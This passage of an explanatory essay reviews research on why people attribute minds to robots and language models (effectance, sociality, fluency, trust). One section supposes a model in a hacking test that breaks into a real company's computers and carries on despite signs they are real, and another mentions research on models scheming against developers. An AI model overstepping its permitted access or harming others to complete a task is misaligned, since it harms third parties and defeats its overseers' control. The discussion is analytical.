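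This supports effectance less than it supports the theory as a whole. The situation could matter because of loneliness or prior knowledge, even if a need to predict played no part. For instance, people with more experience of robots anthropomorphize them less. This may be because they can predict robots better, as effectance would suggest, or because they have learned to think of robots as robots. *We Do Not Anthropomorphize a Robot Based Only on Its Cover* also notes that the theory does not explicitly account for some influences, such as how autonomous a robot is. The review covers 134 experiments selected from a much larger set of search results and was not intended to be systematic. Researchers also measure anthropomorphism in such different ways that, according to the review, general conclusions are difficult.

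In the experiments above, Harris and colleagues counted words, van der Woerdt and Haselager used rating scales, and Waytz and Young had people allocate imaginary money. Someone might describe a triangle as angry and still answer "not at all" when asked whether it has emotions. When two of these studies disagree, the reason may be that they used different measures.

The evidence on sociality motivation is also mixed. Harris and colleagues told some participants that they would probably end up alone in later life, but this had no effect on how much mental language they used about the shapes. PsyPost's *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots* describes an experiment whose result was the opposite of the theory's prediction. People made to feel socially connected anthropomorphized robots more than a control group did, while people made to feel disconnected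 did so about as much as the control group. These results count against sociality motivation as a cause of anthropomorphism. They don't bear on effectance, but they are a reason not to treat support for one part of the theory as support for all of it.

None of the later experiments described here is a direct replication of a 2010 study, meaning a repeat with the same materials and procedure. Van der Woerdt and Haselager took some questions from the 2010 research and found the same link between unpredictability and perceived mind, but they used different machines and varied effort instead of predictability. Eyssel and her colleagues did vary predictability, and added the prospect of a meeting. Such conceptual replications show that a finding applies to more than one device, but when one fails, it is unclear whether the original result was wrong or the new design was too different. The 2010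 payment study would be an especially good candidate for direct replication because it isolated the motive.

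## What the finding implies for opaque AI systems

Very few people could explain why a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gave one answer rather than another. Waytz's theory seems to apply directly to such models. People cannot see how a model works, so its behavior surprises them. Surprise makes them want an explanation, and they find one by attributing a mind to the model. The evidence supports some of these steps much better than others.

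In their 2010 review, Waytz and colleagues call uncertainty about causes one of the basic triggers of the goal to predict and control. In a handbook chapter, *The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, Gray, Yam, Waytz and colleagues list effectance among the reasons people see humanlike minds in machines. They argue that people are fundamentally unsure whether a machine is a mere device or something close to the human it replaces. This uncertainty about what a machine is can persist however regularly the machine behaves. The 2010 experiments did not test whether hidden workings lead to surprise, because they varied how gadgets behaved, not how much people knew about their insides.

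In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Waytz and Moran Cerf argue that people who worry about humanity should be more scared of humans than of AI. Their view of the danger doesn't depend on whether AI systems have minds or seem to.

### Opacity, skill and fluency

A system is opaque if an observer cannot inspect or follow its inner workings, even if its behavior is predictable. Most people don't know how a pocket calculator finds a square root, but they expect it to be right and don't see a mind in it. By contrast, anyone can see how a roulette wheel works, but nobody can predict where the ball will land.

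Language models are opaque to nearly everyone, but much of what they do is easy to predict. Someone who asks a chatbot for a polite email to a landlord will get one. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* points out that people can predict what ChatGPT will say by thinking of it as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant with matching beliefs and goals. This complicates the argument, since people may find the model predictable partly because they attribute a mind to it.

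A chatbot can surprise its users, for example by inventing a source or by answering the same question differently on two days. If effectance is the main reason people see minds in language models, they should see more of a mind after such surprises than during ordinary use.

Chatbots also surprise people by performing well. A stalled car and a chatbot that solves a hard physics problem may both make people want an explanation, but the solution is also evidence of ability. People may credit the chatbot with reasoning simply because they think the problem requires it. A stalled car offers no such evidence of a mind, so surprising failures test effectance better than surprising successes do.

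Fluent language may lead people to see a mind even when it doesn't surprise them. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. People usually hear language from other people and take it to express beliefs and feelings, so coherent, responsive text gives the impression of a mind even to readers who know a computer produced it. In the terms of the 2007 theory, this is elicited agent knowledge.

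The term is a proposal rather than an experimental result, but some evidence supports the idea. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which emotion and self-reflection in a model's dialogue made it seem conscious more than apparent knowledge did. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* gives "I might be wrong" as an example of a phrase that strengthens this impression. A chatbot that ended every reply with those words could seem more conscious even though it would be more predictable.

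### Do heavier users see more of a mind?

In 2023 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 people in the United States. According to the University of Waterloo, about two-thirds of them attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, and those who used it more were more likely to do so. This is the opposite of what one would expect if people saw a mind in a language model mainly because it puzzled them, since people generally find a machine easier to predict as they get used to it.

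Fluency explains the link between heavy use and seeing a mind in ChatGPT more simply than the alternatives do, because heavy users have read more of the model's conversation. Effectance could also explain it, since heavy users run into more strange answers and have more reason to care about predicting a tool they rely on. The causation could also run the other way, if people who see a mind in ChatGPT enjoy using it more and so use it more often.

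The result may also be unstable. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, surveyed another 410 Americans in the summer of 2024. This time 57% thought ChatGPT might have some consciousness, though the average rating was only about 22 on a scale from 1 to 100. Ratings had no significant relationship with how often people used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but they were higher among people who more often used social AI, apps such as Replika and Character AI that offer artificial companions. Each step up the eight-step scale of social AI use was associated with a rating about 4.5 points higher.

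That pattern fits sociality motivation better than effectance. *Digital Companionship* (2025) found a similar contrast. Replika users rated their chatbot's sentience at 5.43 on average, while ChatGPT users rated theirs at 2.14. This gap may not be an effect of using Replika, since people who already find chatbots lifelike may be more likely to sign up for an artificial companion. Colombatto and colleagues also did not ask participants how predictable they found ChatGPT, which is the most important measure for testing effectance.

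### Explanations and errors

Experiments can avoid some of these problems. Effectance theory predicts that people will see less of a mind in a language model if they are told how it works, and more of one if its answers are erratic.

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of explanations, although they did not set out to test effectance. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 Americans without expertise in AI to watch either no video or one of three videos, each less than five minutes long. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and described what they are good for, and the third presented them as companions with intentions. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how far language models possess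 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or feeling tired.

The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. Ratings rose for cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but not for bodily ones such as tiredness. The increase persisted when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned. So a short message can lead people to see more of a mind in a language model even when the model's behavior doesn't change.

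The machine video made people more confident that they could get a language model to do what they want (5.15, against 4.70 with no video), but did not change how much of a mind they saw in it. The tool video had the same pattern. If people attribute minds to make up for a lack of mastery, as the effectance account holds, giving them a feeling of mastery in another way should have made them see less of a mind. Emotional ratings were already low, but cognitive ratings could have fallen substantially. The best defense of effectance is probably that a general lesson about text generation does not help people predict a particular answer.

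In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test with errors. Participants answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, which resembles a malfunction. Some participants rated the mental capacities of language models before this task and others afterward.

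Effectance theory would predict higher ratings afterward. There was no significant difference overall, and in two of the four groups the cognitive ratings fell, from 5.83 to 5.41 among people who had watched the companion video and from 5.33 to 4.79 among those who had watched the tool video. Emotional ratings did not change.

This result fits poorly with the effectance explanation but does not refute it. No group worked with an error-free Theta, so the task itself might have lowered the ratings. The cognitive capacities being rated also included reasoning and knowing things, and a wrong answer is direct evidence against both. A chatbot that contradicts itself mostly seems stupid, whereas an alarm clock that might jump on its owner can seem willful without seeming stupid.

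Colombatto and colleagues also had data on errors. Their participants judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, then received advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT. It actually came from earlier participants, so some people received better advice than others. The accuracy of the advice had almost no correlation with how much intelligence (0.05) or experience (0.03) people attributed to ChatGPT. But participants never learned the right answers, so bad advice may not have surprised them.

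*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports the most realistic of these experiments, in which 115 people each had 18 exchanges with a chatbot. For about half of the participants, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show a minimal, medium or maximal level of warmth and of competence. Raising competence from minimal to maximal increased trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale and reduced frustration by 2.2 points, but had no significant effect on how human the chatbot seemed. Warmth made the chatbot seem 1.3 points more human and 0.6 points more trustworthy.

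The incompetent chatbot didn't seem more human, which suggests that frustration with a machine isn't enough to make people humanize it. But a chatbot that is always unhelpful is easy to predict, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would humanize an erratic one. Kadambi and colleagues conclude that people trust AI more for its apparent coherence and stability than for its social warmth. That is an interpretation, because they varied competence as a whole, and coherence was only one part of it.

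None of these experiments varied unpredictability alone. A better test would compare two equally warm and accurate chatbots, one that gives the same answer whenever someone repeats a question and one that varies its answers. Researchers could then pay half of the participants to predict what the chatbot will say, as in the 2010 payment study.

### When a mental story feels like understanding

In the 2010 studies, people who described things in human terms felt they understood them better, whether or not they did. This is harmless with an alarm clock, but people who feel they understand a system that gives medical advice or drives a car may stop checking what it does.

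The best-known evidence on trust comes from *The Mind in the Machine*, a 2014 paper by Waytz, Heafner and Epley that tested 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. A second had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features and when to use them. A third had the same self-driving car, but it had a name (Iris), a female gender and a recorded human voice that gave the explanations. Late in the drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit the participant's car in a nearly unavoidable crash.

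People with Iris attributed more of a mind to their car than people with the nameless version (7.30 versus 5.86 on a 0-to-10 scale). They also trusted it more, by about half a standard deviation, on a measure that combined questionnaire answers with physical reactions to the crash. Their heart rates rose less and they looked less startled. On the questionnaire alone, the difference in trust between the two self-driving groups was not statistically significant. People with Iris also blamed the car less for the crash.

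Iris drove no better than the nameless car, so the extra trust did not come from better driving. But the experiment tested humanlike cues rather than unpredictability, and the researchers did not ask whether people felt they understood the car. They measured perceived mind with questions such as how smart the car was and how well it could anticipate what was about to happen. Someone could rate a car highly on these because it seemed well engineered, and would then trust it for the same reason. Perceived mind accounted statistically for the extra trust, but this may be partly because both measures reflected how competent the car seemed.

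Waytz, Heafner and Epley mainly present the effect as useful, since a safe self-driving car does no good if people refuse to use it. The worry that people will rely too much on unreliable systems extends their finding, and the evidence for it with language models is mixed. In the survey by Colombatto and colleagues, people who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted it more in general but were no more likely to take its advice. Those who thought it was more intelligent did take its advice more. Chen and colleagues found that the companion video did not make people rely more on Theta's answers. The machine video made people warier of self-contradictory answers, which they accepted 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all groups.

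### Two ways to describe a break-in

Suppose a company is testing how well a language model can hack. The testers tell the model that it is in a simulation, but they have connected it to the internet by mistake, and it breaks into another company's computers. Along the way, it comes across signs that these computers are real but carries on.

Such a break-in would be unexpected and potentially harmful, so people would have good reason to want to know whether it could happen again. Effectance theory predicts that many of them would look for a mental explanation. At least two such explanations are possible, and they lead to different predictions.

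Perhaps the model mistakenly believed that it was in a simulation. If so, it would probably stop when it had clear evidence that a system was real. The signs it passed over count against this explanation, and the clearer they were, the more they count. Or perhaps the model cared more about finishing the task than about whom it might harm. In that case it would probably carry on even after learning that a system was real, and take similar risks in work unrelated to hacking, such as deleting someone's files to free up space.

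For an engineer who has to prevent a repeat next week, a mechanical description is more useful than one about what the model believed or cared about. In mechanical terms, training had made the model likely to produce commands that complete an assigned task, the instructions described a simulation, and the network carried the commands to real computers. The right network settings would have kept the same commands from reaching any outside system, whatever the model believed. Further training or different instructions should also change how often the model produces such commands.

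But the mechanical description is little help in predicting how a model will respond to a new kind of evidence, because nobody can work that out from the billions of numbers inside it. Calling the model reckless at least gives researchers something to test. They could rerun the scenario with increasingly strong evidence that the target is real, and record at what point the attacks stop.

Mental descriptions can also suggest too much. Someone who hears that a model knowingly broke into a company's computers may assume that it also tried to hide the break-in, as a human burglar would. But a person who thought the break-in was an exercise would have no reason to hide it. If investigators found no attempt at concealment, that would be somewhat more consistent with the model mistaking the break-in for an exercise than with it acting like a burglar.

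### Are mental terms justified?

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) warn against reading human motives into what AI systems do. They compare research on whether AI systems scheme, or covertly pursue their own goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In their view, the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing for, and research on scheming has similar weaknesses. A transcript in which a model seems to plot against its developers is only an anecdote unless researchers also test what the model does when the supposed motive is absent.

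Gray and colleagues use chimpanzees to make nearly the opposite point. Researchers could easily follow chimpanzees' behavior when describing it in mental terms, such as one animal being angry at another. When they tried to avoid those terms, they were left with lists of movements that made no sense. The two lessons are compatible because mental terms can work well in one area and badly in another, as they did for chimpanzees' quarrels and their supposed grammar.

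Dennett's reasoning leads to much the same conclusion. He thinks we are justified in talking about a system's beliefs and goals as long as treating it as a rational agent predicts its behavior well. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* sets out a stronger argument that draws on the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that explaining people's behavior by their beliefs and desires works because beliefs and desires really exist in the brain. By the same logic, successful predictions about a language model would be a reason to think that it has real mental states. Users and safety researchers don't need to go this far, because they can predict that a model will keep trying to finish its task without deciding whether it has desires in the sense that people do.

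In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) distinguish inflationists, who think at least some everyday mental terms fit language models, from deflationists, who think none do. Deflationists might use effectance to argue that if people see minds in language models because they want to predict them, perhaps the models have no minds.

Effectance motivation can weaken one kind of evidence that an opaque AI system has a mind. People attribute minds even to alarm clocks, so the fact that many of them see a mind in ChatGPT is weak evidence that it has one. But this motivation isn't evidence that ChatGPT lacks a mind. People also attribute thoughts and feelings to their spouses and colleagues partly to predict what they will do, and they are right that those people have minds.
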